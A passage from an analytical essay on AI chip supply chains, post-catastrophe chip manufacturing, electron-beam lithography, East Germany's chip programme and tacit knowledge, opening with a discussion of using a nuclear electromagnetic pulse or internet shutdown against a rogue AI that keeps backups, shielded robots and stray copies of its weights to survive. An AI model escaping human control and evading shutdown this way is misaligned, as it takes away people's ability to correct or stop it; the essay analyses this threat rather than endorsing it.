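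The fast part of the pulse creates high voltages in anything that conducts electricity, which can burn out small components. Longer wires pick up more energy, so devices on long cables are more vulnerable. A slower part can damage power lines and the equipment connected to them. Vermeer argues that the option would make sense only under four assumptions:

1. The pulse would damage or disrupt enough of the electronics the AI depends on.
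2. The United States would have enough suitable weapons and the means to deliver them.
3. The pulse would do more harm to the AI's ability to achieve its goals than to humanity's efforts to survive.
4. Other nuclear powers would be unlikely to respond with a massive nuclear attack.

The first is doubtful because buildings provide shielding. Metal siding without windows cuts the field inside to about a tenth, and masonry and concrete weaken it by less. Vermeer thinks large computing facilities may be especially well protected. Many modern devices also have some defence against static electricity, which would help them survive. Nobody could know the overall effect without setting off a pulse.

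To illustrate the second, Vermeer supposes that one detonation exposes 100,000 square kilometres to a strong enough field. The world has about 150 million square kilometres of land, so covering a tenth of it would take roughly 150 detonations. Fewer would be needed if a weaker field were enough, or if the AI were confined to a few known data centres. In the latter case, though, cutting off their electricity would probably work better and do far less harm.

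The third assumption is the most important for rebuilding. Chips inside a solid building have some protection, while the power lines outside have much less, so the pulse might destroy connections more reliably than equipment. The AI would lose power too, but it might have shielded robots or backups it could use to restore itself. People would have lost the electricity, computers and communications they needed to fight it. Vermeer warns that the pulse might hurt people more than the AI, without predicting that it would, and says people would have to be sure it would hurt the AI more before acting. Even a successful pulse would probably spare some copies of the weights on unplugged drives.

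On the fourth assumption, other governments would see American nuclear weapons disabling their infrastructure and could easily mistake this for a first strike. A full nuclear exchange might follow, causing the fires and soot that explosions in space would not. Vermeer thinks it may be extremely unlikely that all four assumptions would hold, particularly if the pulse had to cover the whole world.

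Vermeer also considers shutting down the internet, which would break connections without destroying many machines. But the internet has so many alternative routes that a shutdown would probably slow the AI's communications more than stop them, and copies already running would stay where they were. People would then have to find and remove those copies without the internet to coordinate.

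## How concentrated the making of AI chips is

If a catastrophe left most of the world's industry standing, anyone who wanted new AI chips would need to know which suppliers it had hit, because some steps in making a chip have only one supplier. For other steps, one firm or country sells most of the product, but competitors could take over within months.

### From quartz to data centre

An accelerator begins as silicon, which refiners extract from quartz rock. Chips need a much purer grade than most refined silicon, and the main producers of that grade are in Germany, the United States and Japan. China controls 80–90% of the world's refining of silicon, gallium and rare earths, according to *Inside the AI-Led Resource Race* (Van de Graaf, 2025), but that figure is misleading for chips because most refined silicon goes into alloys, silicones and solar panels.

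To make wafers, a manufacturer melts the purified silicon in a crucible and slowly pulls out a single large crystal. The crucible is also made of quartz, which must be pure enough not to contaminate the melt. Between 70% and 90% of the world's supply of this quartz comes from the small town of Spruce Pine, North Carolina, according to Particle.news' *Sibelco Resumes High-Purity Quartz Production in North Carolina Post-Hurricane*. Two companies mine it there. Shin-Etsu and SUMCO, both Japanese, make about half of all wafers.

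The fab then needs light-sensitive coatings called photoresists, most of the advanced ones from Japan. It also needs helium to carry heat away from the wafer and neon for the lasers in the older deep ultraviolet lithography machines, which leading-edge fabs still use for many layers. For the finest layers, they need EUV machines from ASML with mirrors from ZEISS. American and Japanese firms, chiefly Applied Materials, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron, supply most of the equipment for the other steps.

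Taiwan's share of the chipmaking itself depends on which chips are counted. The New York Times reporter Mickle, in *The looming Taiwan chip disaster that Silicon Valley has long ignored*, puts it at 90% of high-end chips. *Taiwan at the Core* (2026), a book on chip policy, puts it at over 78% of the whole foundry market, which includes all chips, old types as well as new, that one company makes to another's design. The share is higher still for the processors that train frontier models, which Van de Graaf says TSMC makes almost exclusively in Taiwan.

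Three companies make nearly all high-bandwidth memory: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and the American firm Micron, which makes most of its supply in Taiwan and Japan. TSMC does most of the packaging that joins this memory to the processor. It has 11 advanced packaging plants, all in Taiwan, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap* (2026). When TSMC's Arizona fab made its first AI chip for Nvidia in 2025, the chip still had to go to Taiwan for packaging.

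LaRocca (2026), in *Chips see historic growth amid intensifying global competition*, counts more than 4,500 packaged chips in one AI server rack. If 72 of them are GPUs, as in Nvidia's standard cabinet, over 98% are other chips, such as memory, network chips and small voltage regulators. A rack cannot run without these, though factories in many countries make the simple ones.

The data centre also needs transformers to lower the grid's voltage to a level its equipment can use. Many firms make them, but Hunterbrook, a news outlet, reported an average wait of 120 weeks in 2024.

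Estimates of replacement time are harder to find than market shares. The industry site SemiWiki quotes TSMC chief executive C.C. Wei as saying that a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to reach full output. *The Silicon Leash*, a post on dnhkng's personal blog, says that a chipmaker needs two to three years to approve a new supplier of chemicals, and that ASML spent 17 years and more than €6 billion developing EUV. The table uses these figures where they apply. The other times are rough guesses, and all of them assume that the rest of the world's industry still works.

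| Step | Leading suppliers | Share | Time to replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quartz for crucibles | Sibelco and The Quartz Corp (Spruce Pine, US) | 70–90% | 1–3 years |
| Chip-grade silicon | Firms in Germany, the US and Japan | No single leader | 2–4 years |
| Wafers | Shin-Etsu, SUMCO (Japan) | About half | 2–4 years |
| Advanced photoresists | Several firms in Japan | Most | 2–3 years |
| Helium | US, Qatar, Russia | Qatar about 30% before 2026 | Months, from other producers |
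| EUV machines | ASML (Netherlands) | All | 10 years or more |
| EUV mirrors | ZEISS (Germany) | All | 10 years or more |
| High-end processors | TSMC (Taiwan) | About 90% | 3–5 years |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Nearly all | 3–5 years |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC (Taiwan) | Most | 2–3 years |
| Large transformers | Many firms | No single leader | About 2 years' wait |

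### Market share and irreplaceability

Market share shows how much would disappear at first if a supplier failed. The lasting damage also depends on how quickly others could take over. Suppose a share *s* of supply is lost, rivals can quickly make up a share *e*, full replacement takes *T* months, and stocks cover the gap for the first *b* months. The loss, in months of normal supply, is roughly

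(s − e) × (T − b)

or zero if either bracket is negative.

Other countries can sometimes replace a supplier with a large share, as happened with Taiwan's helium. Taiwan's chipmakers got nearly 88% of their imported rare gases from Qatar in 2025, up from 46% four years earlier (Hsiao, 2026, *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*). Qatar's production stopped at the start of March 2026. Customs data show that by mid-July the United States had become the leading source of helium for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan (Wang, 2026, *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*). If the switch took four and a half months and stocks lasted three, Taiwan lost at most about 1.3 months of normal supply. The loss was probably smaller, since American helium must have started arriving before July.

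ZEISS is the opposite case. The world spent $795.6 billion on chips in 2025, by LaRocca's figures, and ZEISS's income from EUV mirrors is a tiny fraction of that, because ASML delivers only a few dozen EUV machines a year. But nobody else can make the mirrors. Suppose ZEISS's works burned down, a replacement took ten years, and ASML had a year's worth of mirrors in stock. Then *s* is 1 and *e* is 0, and the world would lose nine years' worth of new EUV machines. Fabs could keep making chips with the machines they have, but they could not expand and would have trouble with repairs. The ten years is a guess, and rebuilding might be faster than the first time, because engineers would know that the mirrors can be made and might have ZEISS's drawings and former staff.

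### Four interruptions

People often claim that the chip supply chain is fragile, which can be tested by whether past accidents and wars caused long stoppages. Four cases since 2011 suggest that chipmakers cope well with losing a material but less well with losing a factory.

The earthquake that struck Japan in March 2011 shut a Renesas plant in Naka that made microcontrollers, the small chips that run engines, brakes and other parts of a car. Japanese carmakers cut production sharply, partly because they lacked these chips. Renesas moved some of the work to other factories, and carmakers and other customers sent as many as 2,500 people a day to help with repairs. Production restarted after about three months, and supply returned to its earlier level after about six. The same earthquake stopped a Shin-Etsu plant that made roughly a fifth of the world's wafers, but chipmakers had little trouble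 during the weeks it was closed because they had stocks and other suppliers.

Ukraine supplied roughly half of the world's chip-grade neon before 2022. Its two main producers, in Mariupol and Odesa, stopped work after the Russian invasion. Prices rose steeply, but no major fab is known to have closed for lack of neon. Chipmakers had stocks, recycled more of the gas, and bought from China and elsewhere. Some firms had also looked for other sources after neon prices jumped in 2014, when Russia seized Crimea.

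Hurricane Helene closed both of Spruce Pine's quartz producers in late September 2024. Sibelco restarted a little over ten days later, according to Tom's Hardware's *Quartz mine crucial for making chips reopens*. The Quartz Corp took longer. Mining Weekly's *North Carolina quartz mine owner says Helene damage was minimal* reported that Sibelco's damage was minor and its finished stock was safe. Customers therefore mainly had to wait for power and transport. This short closure of a mine that survived gives little idea of what would happen if the mines were destroyed, especially since the companies keep their production volumes secret and outsiders cannot tell how long stocks would last.

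The fourth interruption, the helium shortage of 2026, is by far the longest. Tom's Hardware's *The global helium shortage is a direct threat* reports that Iranian strikes on 28 February hit Ras Laffan, an industrial site in Qatar, and removed roughly 30% of the world's helium from the market within days. The closure of the Strait of Hormuz also stopped shipments. Helium is shipped as an extremely cold liquid that slowly boils away, so some escaped from containers stuck on the route. For the same reason, fabs cannot simply stockpile years' worth of it.

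Analysts disagreed about how much the helium disruption would hurt the chip industry. At the end of March, Hutcheson's *The Iran War's Helium disconnect* (2026) predicted that it would probably be a "nothing burger" for chip sales, because the industry's supply managers react quickly. Oxford Economics' *Chip sector has enough helium, for now* (2026) also saw no immediate threat to production. In June, however, Kara's *Helium Supply Shock and Semiconductor Volatility* (2026) said that East Asian fabs had almost used up their 60 to 90 days of emergency stock and would have to ration helium over the next three months.

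The optimists have been closer to right so far. Reuters' *Helium Shipment Disruption Begins Impacting Chip Production* (2026) reported in March that some production had suffered. But in November, Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) cited a chemist who follows the shortage and had not heard of any company closing a plant. One small American chipmaker said that one of its three suppliers had restricted deliveries. LaRocca quotes a forecast that world chip sales will nearly double in 2026, to $1.5 trillion. Sales are a poor measure of output when prices are rising, but TSMC's record earnings that summer are hard to reconcile with a severe shortage of working fabs.

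Nobody found a substitute for helium. About 30% of the usual supply was still missing in November, eight months after the strikes. Chipmakers seem to have kept going by using their stocks and buying more of the remaining supply at higher prices. Japan's largest supplier raised its helium prices by more than 30% on average from July, according to DIGITIMES's *China moves to build helium reserve* (2026). Other users presumably went without. Fabs can outbid buyers such as party balloon shops, but that protects them only while the shortage is smaller than the amount those buyers normally use.

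Russia also restricted helium exports in April to protect its own supply (St. John, 2026, *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors*), and China imposed a temporary export ban. Asian chipmakers now depend heavily on the United States for helium instead of Qatar, which *Asian chipmakers' shift to US helium raises concentration risk* (Wang, 2026) identifies as a new weakness. The American government could not have supplied them from a national reserve, because it finished selling its own in 2024.

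These cases are good evidence that chipmaking can continue after losing an important supplier, but much weaker evidence about a large catastrophe. In all four, customers had money, ships were sailing almost everywhere, and the engineers were alive. None destroyed a leading-edge fab or a company that makes lithography machines.

### If East Asian chipmaking disappeared

A regional catastrophe would destroy the fabs themselves. Nobody publishes a complete count of leading-edge capacity outside East Asia, but two comparisons give a range.

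The first estimate compares how many wafers each company can process. TSMC makes its newest generation of chips, 2-nanometre, only in Taiwan. Tom's Hardware estimates from earlier reports that TSMC will be able to start about 90,000 wafers of these chips a month by the end of 2026. Intel's most advanced fab, in Arizona, can reportedly start about 40,000 a month at full capacity. That would be 31% of the two companies' total, but this overstates what would survive, because it leaves out Samsung's Korean fabs and TSMC's larger output of slightly older chips, and assumes that Intel's new fab is already running at full capacity.

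The second comparison uses revenue from processes that use EUV. TSMC earned about $62 billion from these in 2025, and Tom's Hardware puts Intel's equivalent at no more than about $3.6 billion, or 5% of the combined total. The 5% figure is probably too low as a guide to capacity, because Intel makes most of its chips for itself, so its manufacturing revenue depends on internal prices, and because the comparison counts TSMC's Arizona output as Taiwanese.

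Roughly 5–15% of the world's capacity for high-end processors would therefore remain if the loss happened now. The upper end includes Intel's new fab and TSMC's first Arizona fab, which makes somewhat older chips that are still good enough for AI. The share should rise. TrendForce, as reported by SemiMedia, estimates that the United States will have about 28% of advanced capacity by 2030. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *Semiconductors Power the Modern World* forecasts the same share for 2032. Mickle gives a much lower figure of 10% in 2030, but it covers chips of every kind.

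Accelerators need memory and packaging as well as processors, and the scarcest part limits how many can be made. After a regional loss, that part would probably be memory. With the plants in South Korea, Taiwan and Japan gone, almost no production of high-bandwidth memory would be left. Designers could switch to ordinary memory, which would make each accelerator slower but might be the only way to make any for a year or two. Packaging looks easier to replace because Intel already packages advanced chips for other companies, although TSMC's first packaging plant in Arizona is only in early construction, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026).

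#### How long replacement would take

In 2021, the Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association estimated that replacing Taiwan's contract chipmakers would take at least three years and $350 billion. Three years is very optimistic, because by Wei's figures a single new fab takes at least that long even when the industry is working normally. TSMC completed the building for its second Arizona fab in 2025 but does not expect volume production there until the second half of 2027.

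Growth rates give another estimate. If a share *r* of capacity survives and grows by a fraction *g* each year, it returns to its old level after

ln(1/r) / ln(1 + g) years.

TSMC plans to expand its 2-nanometre capacity by 70% a year through 2028, which Tom's Hardware calls extraordinarily aggressive. TSMC's capacity for the two previous generations has been growing by about 25% a year.

| Capacity that survives | Time to recover at 70% a year | Time to recover at 25% a year |
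|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.6 years | 13.4 years |
| 15% | 3.6 years | 8.5 years |
| 28% (forecast for 2030–32) | 2.4 years | 5.7 years |

The faster rate would be hard to match. TSMC is achieving it with experienced staff and a complete set of Asian suppliers, and the survivors would have neither. But survivors would have a stronger motive than TSMC's pursuit of profit, because they would be trying to end an economic crisis. Five to ten years seems a fair estimate for processors if the loss happened soon, and the first few years would be the worst. Memory could take as long, because its makers would have almost nothing to expand from.

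Money would probably not be the main limit on replacing TSMC's factories. TSMC spent nearly $240 billion on new capacity over the last ten years, and its 2026 spending could reach $64 billion, according to *TSMC commits another $100 billion to Arizona* (James, 2026). Building the same capacity elsewhere would cost more, since chips made in the United States cost over 25% more than Taiwanese ones. But even $500 billion would be a small part of the more than $4 trillion that LaRocca says governments and companies expect to invest in AI data centres through 2028. It would also be much less than the damage from losing Taiwan's chips, which a 2022 industry report obtained by Mickle estimated would reduce American economic output by 11%, or about $2.5 trillion. Many large technology companies had only enough chips in stock to operate for several months.

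Rebuilding quickly would be harder, partly because so many fabs would be ordering the same equipment. East Asian fabs hold most of the EUV machines that ASML has ever delivered, and ASML would need several years to replace them. The timing would also depend heavily on whether the war spared Japan's suppliers of wafers and photoresists. If it did, new fabs elsewhere could keep buying from them. If not, other firms would have to learn to make these materials while the fabs were being built. If a fab takes four years and wafers and photoresists take three each, rebuilding would take four years if all the work happened at once, but ten if each step had to wait for the one before.

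All these estimates depend on ASML and its European suppliers surviving. A hemisphere-wide catastrophe would destroy them along with the fabs, so Wei's estimate of three to five years would no longer apply. The survivors would have to make do with simpler chips or redevelop EUV lithography, which took ASML 17 years with a working industry around it.

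## How small an economy could make useful chips

Today's chip industry doesn't show how small a working one could be. Fabs compete on the cost of each chip, and the cheapest way to make billions of chips is to buy from thousands of specialised suppliers that each serve the whole world. Survivors of a catastrophe would have no competitors, so they could choose simple production methods over cheap ones and accept chips that were slow, wasted electricity and cost a hundred times as much. But because of the physics of chipmaking, they would still need a larger economy than one good factory.

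### Why a fab needs other industries

A transistor works because the fab adds traces of other elements to the silicon, in some places only one foreign atom for every 50 million silicon atoms. Silicon that was 99.99% pure would contain 5,000 times that many impurities. The water, gases and acids that touch the wafer must also be extremely clean. A society that makes chips therefore needs a chemical industry and instruments that can detect contamination of a few parts per billion.

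Leading-edge chipmaking also needs reliable machines, because losses compound over 1,000 or more production steps. If each of 1,000 steps ruins 0.1% of the chips, 37% survive. If each ruins 1%, only about one in 23,000 survives. A simple chip with 100 steps could be made with the less reliable machines, and 37% would still survive.

Chipmaking equipment includes furnaces, vacuum pumps, etchers and microscopes, and its makers need precise valves, bearings, lenses and motors. Most of the industries that make these machines and parts also serve other customers, so a country with a broad engineering industry would have a head start over a richer one that relied on farming or mining.

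### The cost of a fab per head

The consulting firm IBS estimates that a fab able to start 50,000 wafers a month of 2-nanometre chips costs about $28 billion (Morphy, *A 2nm-capable wafer fab will come with a $28 billion tag*). Creative Strategies' *Foundry Economics in the AI Age* gives $28–30 billion, up from roughly $16 billion for the 5-nanometre generation. James puts TSMC's latest Arizona commitment at $100 billion for at least four fabs plus packaging plants, or at most $25 billion per fab.

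Older fabs were much cheaper. AMD's Fab 36 in Dresden, which opened in 2005 to make 90-nanometre chips, cost about $2.5 billion at the time.

| Population | Cost per head of a 2-nanometre fab | Cost per head of a 90-nanometre fab |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million (New Zealand) | $5,600 | $500 |
| 50 million (roughly South Korea) | $560 | $50 |
| 500 million (a little more than South America) | $56 | $5 |

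Five million people could hardly afford the newer fab, but 50 million could, if they were as rich as South Koreans are now. They would not need to run it at full capacity. The fab's $28 billion cost comes to about $9,300 a wafer when spread over five years of full production, and $930,000 a wafer at 1% of that production. One wafer holds the processors for roughly 30 accelerators, so even at 1%, the fab would add about $31,000 to the cost of each accelerator, close to what an Nvidia accelerator sold for in 2022. Phones made this way would be extremely expensive, but a government that badly wanted AI might pay that much for accelerators.

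Replacing the suppliers is a bigger problem. These prices apply only if the buyer can order machines from companies that have already spent decades developing them. An isolated society would also have to pay for that development, then build a lithography machine factory that might have only one customer. It would face the same problem with the lenses, the lasers and the purest chemicals.

Design is another fixed cost, because a chip takes the same work to design whether the fab makes ten or ten million. Stokes (2000), in *Constructing Socialism*, a history of East German technology, reports that Intel's first microprocessor took nine person-months to develop in 1971, and that its more complex 1981 chip took 100 person-years, or 133 times as much work.

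### What older chips could do

Survivors could avoid much of this expense by making older kinds of chip. The industry labels each generation of chips with a length, which once described real features on the chip but for recent generations is mostly a marketing name.

| Generation | First mass production | Main equipment |
|---|---|---|
| 10 micrometres | About 1971 | Masks held against the wafer, mercury lamps, furnaces, baths of acid |
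| 1 micrometre | Mid-1980s | Projectors that shrink the mask's image, ion implanters, plasma etchers |
| 90 nanometres | About 2004 | Deep ultraviolet lasers, polishing machines, copper plating |
| 28 nanometres | About 2011 | Projectors with water between lens and wafer, tools that deposit single layers of atoms |
| 7 nanometres, without EUV | 2018 | The same projectors, with several exposures for each fine layer |

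Water helps because it lets the optics take in a wider cone of light, with a numerical aperture of 1.35. The Rayleigh formula then gives a smallest feature of 40 nanometres for a wavelength of 193 nanometres and a k₁ of 0.28. To print smaller features without EUV, a fab splits one dense pattern into several sparser ones and prints them in turn. This takes longer, and any misalignment between the exposures can ruin the chip.

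Nvidia's B200, the 1,000-watt accelerator in the Korean cluster described earlier, can do about 2,250 trillion calculations a second at the precision developers commonly use for training. Dividing that figure by an older chip's speed gives the number of older chips needed to match it.

| Older Nvidia chip | Generation | Chips to match one B200 | Power to match one B200 | Power to match the Korean cluster of 512 |
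|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (2020) | 7 nanometres, without EUV | 7 | 3 kilowatts | 1.5 megawatts |
| Tesla M40 (2015) | 28 nanometres | 330 | 83 kilowatts | 42 megawatts |
| GeForce 8800 GTX (2006) | 90 nanometres | 6,500 | 1,000 kilowatts | 520 megawatts |

Losing EUV would therefore be a tolerable setback for AI. Even the 90-nanometre cluster is imaginable, since the 800 megawatts from New Zealand's Manapouri dam could run it. It would need 3.3 million chips, which a fab starting 5,000 wafers a month could make in about a year if half the chips on each wafer worked. Connecting the chips might be harder than making them, because they must exchange data constantly during training, and many would sit idle waiting for it.

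Much older chips would be useless for this. Intel's 486 processor of 1989, from the one-micrometre generation, could do perhaps two million such calculations a second, so matching a single B200 would take over a billion of them.

The table understates what the 28- and 90-nanometre generations could do, because its chips were designed for graphics and for more precise arithmetic than AI needs. Google's first AI chip, from 2015, belonged to the same 28-nanometre generation as the M40 but did only simple 8-bit arithmetic. About 50 of them match a B200 at that arithmetic, and together they draw less than 4 kilowatts. The true gap is larger, because Google's chips had slow memory and could run models but not train them. Still, survivors who knew how modern accelerators are laid out could get far more from an old fab than its original customers did.

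Running a saved model is easier still. About 1,800 of the 2006 graphics cards would together have enough memory to hold all of Kimi K3.1 Pro. They would draw about 280 kilowatts, and the replies would be slow.

### Electron beams instead of EUV

Survivors might also make the finest features with electron-beam machines instead of EUV. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes suggested this in a forum debate about whether an AI could be self-sufficient, where he argued that a minimal chip industry could be far simpler than the real one. Electron-beam machines have finer resolution than EUV and are much easier to build, but they are very slow, so he imagined warehouses with millions of them. The commenter he was debating replied that the AI's power supply would fail first, and did not address electron beams.

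An electron-beam machine draws the pattern directly, like a pen. LNF Wiki's *Electron beam lithography*, a guide for users of a University of Michigan laboratory, explains that the beam changes how easily a coating on the wafer dissolves, so that a developer liquid then removes either the exposed or the unexposed parts. The beam can be extremely fine because an electron's wavelength is

λ = h / √(2meV)

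where h is Planck's constant, m and e are the electron's mass and charge, and V is the voltage that accelerates it. Ramm (2018), in *Electron Beam Lithography*, gives 1.2 nanometres at a single volt, already far below the 13.5 of EUV light. At 100,000 volts it is about 0.004. In practice, electrons scatter inside the coating and knock others loose, which blurs the pattern, but a commercial machine described by LaPedus, in *Multibeam Debuts Next-Gen E-Beam Lithography Tool*, still resolves features below 5 nanometres.

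Byrnes is also right that electron-beam machines are simpler. They need no mask, tin plasma or ZEISS mirrors, and they can move the wafer more slowly. An EUV machine, as the University of Illinois' *Computer creation and supply chains* describes, has to jerk the wafer and mask back and forth at 20 times the acceleration of gravity while tracking their positions to the nanometre.

It takes a great deal of time. The minimum for one layer is

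time = dose × exposed area / beam current

Reasonable values for fine work are a dose of 100 microcoulombs per square centimetre and a current of one nanoampere. If the pattern covers half of a standard 300-millimetre wafer, the exposed area is about 350 square centimetres, and one electron-beam machine takes 410 days to write the layer. An EUV machine prints a layer on about 200 wafers an hour. Matching it would take about two million electron-beam machines, which agrees well with Byrnes's picture of warehouses holding millions of them.

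There is little room to lower the dose or raise the current. At the assumed dose, about 620 electrons land on a square 10 nanometres wide, and that number varies randomly by around 4%. At a tenth of the dose, the variation would be 13%, and many features would come out misshapen. Raising the current spreads the beam, because electrons repel one another. Many coatings for very fine work need several times the dose assumed here, so two million may be too low.

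But survivors would not need to match an EUV machine. The two processors in a B200-sized accelerator have a combined area of about 16 square centimetres. If half of that is exposed, one machine needs about nine days for each layer, or half a year for the 20 or so finest layers. It could do the fine printing for two accelerators a year, so 1,000 machines could do it for 2,000 accelerators, about four times as many as the Korean team used. Older light-based projectors could print the coarser layers. The proposal looks much more practical at this scale than as a replacement for the whole industry.

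This approach could still fail if the chip's layers don't line up precisely enough. SemiAnalysis' *How to Kill 2 Monopolies with 1 Tool* says that successive layers in the most advanced processes should line up to within roughly 1.0–1.2 nanometres, and that this is much more difficult when different machines print them. Printing every layer of a chip on the same machine would avoid the mismatch, but that machine would have to hold its position through months of vibration and temperature changes, or keep correcting itself against marks on the wafer. Electron beams also replace only the printing, so the survivors would still need the etching, deposition and pure materials of a leading-edge fab.

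Faster electron-beam machines would help. Some use many beams, but Mapper, a Dutch company that tried to sell one to chipmakers, went bankrupt in 2018. A team at the SLAC National Accelerator Laboratory in California is developing another electron-based system. *Nanoscale Lithography*, from Stanford's Office of Technology Licensing (OTL), says it delivers the resolution and throughput of EUV at a tenth of the cost, but the office has an interest in making it sound good. If the system works in a fab, EUV would no longer be the hardest part of the chip industry to replace.

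### East Germany's megabit chip

The best real-world test of a small chip industry is East Germany, which had about 16.7 million people and faced a Western embargo on advanced technology. In 1977 its leaders learned that they were up to nine years behind in microelectronics (Marotz 2014, *On the way to world class*). They decided to catch up and to make as much as possible at home.

East Germany had good foundations. *Werner Hartmann und der Aufbau der Mikroelektronikindustrie in der DDR* (Augustine 2003) describes physicists who had already mastered the science behind microchips. The country also had Carl Zeiss Jena, the eastern branch of the company whose western branch went on to make ASML's mirrors. In February 1986 the Politburo ordered a one-megabit memory chip, which required features of about one micrometre. According to the German weekly Jungle World, engineers presented working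 samples less than three years later. East German firms had built electron-beam writers, etchers and other lithography machines for the project.

Mass production was harder. Stokes cites an early 1988 report that the project lacked about half the equipment for pilot production and 30% of its staff. Marotz says each chip would have cost 100 times as much as Toshiba's version, which had been in mass production for two years. Low output was one reason for such costs. An East German factory made about half a million of an earlier memory chip, but would have needed to make 120 million to be economic by international standards. Meanwhile, by July 1989, IBM was expanding production of more advanced four-megabit chips in West Germany (Los Angeles Times, 1989).

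Stokes estimates that microelectronics research and development cost about 20 billion marks between 1981 and 1988. That is a total of 1,200 marks a person over eight years, close to one month's average wage. The programme deprived other industries of investment, but a society that considered chips essential could afford it.

East Germany was also far from self-reliant. Toshiba supplied expertise and equipment until American pressure stopped it in the early 1980s. The secret police, the Stasi, smuggled in Western machines, sometimes at twice the list price. In January 1989 the Stasi warned that production of the megabit chip was in danger because one machine, an American ion implanter, was stuck in Argentina on its way to East Germany. Stokes thinks the prototype that the East German leader, Erich Honecker, took to Moscow may have been bought in the West. A country with no foreign suppliers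 would probably have done worse.

However, East Germany was trying to catch up with competitors whose technology kept improving, which survivors would not have to do. Stokes argues that East Germany's only realistic alternative was to make simpler components and spread them through the economy. Survivors could do that, and could keep improving a single process for decades without it becoming obsolete.

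### Garage fabs and minimal fabs

Much smaller operations can make chips if they buy their materials. In 2021 Sam Zeloof, an American student, made chips with 100 transistors each in his parents' garage, using second-hand and homemade equipment and no clean room. His process was about as advanced as Intel's in 1971. But he started with wafers that a modern supplier had purified, polished and coated, so he still depended on the modern chip industry.

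Japan's Minimal Fab project takes the idea further, with a set of machines each about 30 centimetres wide. Sealed containers protect the wafers between machines, so the building needs no clean room. The wafers are only half an inch across, which makes small batches affordable. However, a whole wafer is smaller than one of the processors in a B200, and the features are around the size of those on East Germany's chips. Fabs like this could help industry recover by making controllers for pumps, power stations and other machines, but they would not produce AI accelerators.

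### After a hemispheric loss

Australia, Brazil and South Africa have about 300 million people between them, so even a 2-nanometre fab would cost less than $100 per person. They have far more people than East Germany had, but its main problem, getting chipmaking machines, would be worse for them because there would be no foreign suppliers left to smuggle from.

Survivors could build on existing fabs. Brazil's state chip company, CEITEC, has a small one designed for 600-nanometre chips, finer than East Germany's. Singapore lies just north of the equator and might escape a war between the northern powers. The Taiwanese company UMC makes 28- and 22-nanometre chips there, so if Singapore survived, it could in principle produce useful AI chips straight away. But its fabs depend on imported wafers, photoresists and spare parts, and might stop within months unless southern countries learned to make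 these.

If the imported machines failed before anyone could replace them, the South would have to repeat much of the industry's history. The original industry took about 18 years to get from one micrometre to 90 nanometres, and 32 to get to 7 nanometres. If the South needed ten years to make its own one-micrometre equipment, about as long as East Germany spent on catching up, and then progressed at the same pace as the original industry, it would have 90-nanometre chips after 28 years and 7-nanometre chips after 42. Either would be good enough to train large models again, although the 90-nanometre chips would need enormous amounts of electricity.

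These figures could easily be wrong by a factor of two. A smaller economy would have fewer engineers and less money for research, so it could take much longer. But it would know which methods had worked, so it could skip decades of dead ends if it still had the knowledge to use them.

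## Written and unwritten knowledge

Some of what survivors would need to know is in textbooks, patents and manuals, and people in a southern country could probably find copies. The rest is tacit, like knowing how to ride a bicycle. Most people who can ride couldn't write down how they keep their balance, and children learn by trying and falling off, with help from someone who can already ride. Similarly, a chip engineer may know that one machine needs slightly more gas than its manual recommends, or that a certain noise means a pump is about to fail.

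When the last person with an unwritten skill dies, anyone who needs it has to work it out again. Nuclear weapons are the best-studied example, because much of the physics has been public for decades while governments have tried to stop experienced designers from helping other countries.

### Whether nuclear weapons could be uninvented

*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) argues that the world could, in a limited sense, uninvent nuclear weapons. If every country stopped designing and building bombs for about two generations, the people with practical experience would die without training successors. A later government would still have the physics and perhaps the old drawings, but it would have to reinvent much of the bomb.

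A version of this argument in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* begins with Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. The physicists already understood the basic idea when they arrived in 1943. One of them, Edward Teller, recalled that his friend Eugene Wigner, also a physicist, had warned him not to join because designing the bomb would be easy once there was enough plutonium. The first plan provided for 38 scientists and assistants, but less than three years later the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000. Part of the growth came from a decision to purify plutonium on site, but much came from engineering problems that had looked trivial on paper.

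MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly 50 current and former staff of nuclear weapons laboratories. The designers said they relied on judgement gained from tests and from working with older colleagues, and that even the best computer models were only approximations. Many opposed a ban on nuclear testing, so they had a reason to say this. But the minority who favoured a ban did not dispute it, and neither did the laboratories' computer specialists, who might have been expected to defend their models.

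The third kind of evidence is how long other countries took to build a bomb. Britain set out to copy an American design and had over 20 scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, but it still needed five years, longer than the Americans had taken to design the original. China had nobody with experience of a successful bomb project and needed about nine years. American officials say that China later gave Pakistan a complete, tested design, and that Pakistan then spent several years getting it to work.

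From the mid-1970s Iraq bought computers, furnaces and precision instruments, mostly from Western companies, but it still had no nuclear bomb by 1991. MacKenzie blames much of this failure on a shortage of skilled people, although Israel had also destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor.

These times are hard to interpret, as MacKenzie acknowledges. Almost every country had to produce its own plutonium or enriched uranium, which takes enormous factories. Nobody knows how quickly the designers would have finished if they'd had the material from the start. Some governments were also in more of a hurry than others.

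### The advantage of knowing it can be done

The main objection is that later programmes, unlike the first, had proof that a bomb would work. The Soviet Union had only a modest project until Hiroshima, and then made the bomb a top priority. Britain's test in 1952 helped persuade the French that a country didn't have to be a superpower to build one. Later designers also knew which approaches had succeeded, so they could concentrate on one of them. Of the four countries known to have followed the United States from atomic to hydrogen bombs, three made that step faster than the Americans had.

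MacKenzie accepts this objection, and adds that people can bring skills from related industries such as nuclear power. He compares the need for tacit knowledge to friction, which slows things down. He thinks keeping the world free of nuclear weapons would also require governments to control the materials and be persuaded that they were safer without a bomb. Even the best-known argument for uninvention therefore supports only a delay, and anything longer would depend on continuing political effort.

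The advantage would be at least as large for AI. Survivors of almost any catastrophe would remember that computers had held conversations and proved theorems. They would probably also remember that people had achieved this by training very large neural networks on text, an approach many experts doubted would work until companies tried it.

### Fogbank

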